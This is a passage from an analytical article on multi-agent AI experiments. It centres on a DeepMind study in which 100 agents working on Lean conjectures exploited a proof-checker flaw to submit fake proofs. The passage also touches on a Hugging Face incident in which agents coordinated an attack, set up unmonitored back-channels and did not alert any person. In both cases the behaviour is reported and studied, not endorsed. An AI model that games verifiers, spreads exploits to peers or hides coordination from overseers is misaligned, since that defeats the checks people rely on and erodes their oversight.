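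The best support for Patel's word is that knowledge outlasted the agents that produced it. PHASEONE10841 handed over its notes, and a later set of agents rediscovered the board after 13 July and adopted signed messages from the earlier agents. The "fall" is weaker evidence about the group. A large fraction of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, had stopped by early on 12 July, many at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down.

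### Cheating and whistleblowing among 100 agents

Google DeepMind's experiment had a legitimate message board from the start. The technology site tbreak reports that Davide Paglieri and five colleagues gave 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro 71 mathematical conjectures written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. The resulting paper, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, appeared in September 2026.

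Much of the coordination was built into the setup. Kumari (2026) explains in *Can AI agents police each other?* that agents were prompted to act like researchers at a shared conference and that proofs had to be mathematically genuine. The agents had the public board, private messages and a channel for reporting problems. Every proof the checker accepted went automatically into a library that all the agents could read.

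According to Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026), the agents solved 37 problems in the first hour. Then one of them discovered a flaw in the checker that let it turn a hard conjecture into a trivial statement. Fake proofs of the remaining 34 problems followed within 27 minutes. DeepMind sorted the agents by what they did:

| Behaviour | Agents |
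|---|---|
| Used the flaw deliberately | 9 |
| Resisted at first, then used it after seeing others get ahead | 5 |
| Refused to use it, and in some cases reported it | 24 |
| Never noticed it | 62 |

The spread of the cheating is fairly good evidence that agents influenced one another. In the first hour, about one agent in 100 discovered the flaw. Independent discovery at that rate would produce about 0.45 more discoveries, on average, in the next 27 minutes. If the other 13 agents that used the flaw all did so in that time, the rate was nearly 30 times higher.

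Part of that increase could have a common cause. The cheating began when the agents reached the harder conjectures, which gave all of them a new reason to look for shortcuts at about the same time. But Kumari also describes the technique spreading directly between agents. They could read the fake proofs in the library, some saved the technique in their own notes, and others learned of it through private messages. To measure how much the library contributed, DeepMind could give isolated agents only the hard conjectures and count how many found the flaw.

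There is less evidence that the opposition spread. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* describes how the opponents audited proofs, warned others, boycotted the work and proposed repairs. But all 100 agents had the rule against cheating in their prompts, so 24 of them could have objected separately after seeing the same fake proofs. Their training data also contained plenty of text about fraud and whistleblowers. A simple single-agent baseline would be to put a fake proof in the library of an agent working alone and see whether it complains. If about 24 of every 38 lone agents complained, group effects would not be needed to explain the split between cheats and opponents.

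The five agents that gave in already knew about the flaw and changed course after seeing others get ahead, so they are the clearest sign of social influence on the choice to cheat. But they may have responded more to the shrinking number of unsolved problems than to the other agents' example. DeepMind could separate the two explanations by removing problems from the list without showing that anyone had cheated.

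We can't infer much from these percentages about what another group would do. Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 14 used it, or 37%. If these were independent choices, the true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 53%. But the agents read one another's proofs and warnings, so their choices amount to one observation of one group. If the agent that found the flaw had reported it instead of using it, the library might never have contained a fake proof to copy. Only repeated runs could show how much the outcome depended on that agent's choice.

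### Would open channels keep agents honest?

In the Hugging Face incident, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. Some wrote that they had no way to do so. The DeepMind agents had a reporting channel, and some used it, although skybrian notes in a discussion of the paper on the forum Tildes that nobody was monitoring it. Having a channel may explain why some of the DeepMind agents reported and the Hugging Face agents didn't.

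Paglieri and colleagues recommend giving agents open, monitored channels, because depriving them of legitimate ones "only encourages them to establish unmonitored back-channels", as quoted in The Indian Express. The OpenAI agents did improvise channels when they had no official one. But the OpenAI and DeepMind agents also ran on different models and had different tasks, prompts and training. The DeepMind experiment had no version without a board, so it could not show what the same agents would have done without one.

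OpenAI seems to be working on both possible causes. The contents page of its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists security measures and closer monitoring alongside changes to pretraining and reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour). If OpenAI introduces all of these together and the message boards stop appearing, it will be hard to tell which change worked. Testing the retrained model in a harmless copy of the original setup, with the shared software store still open, would show whether training alone had stopped the behaviour.
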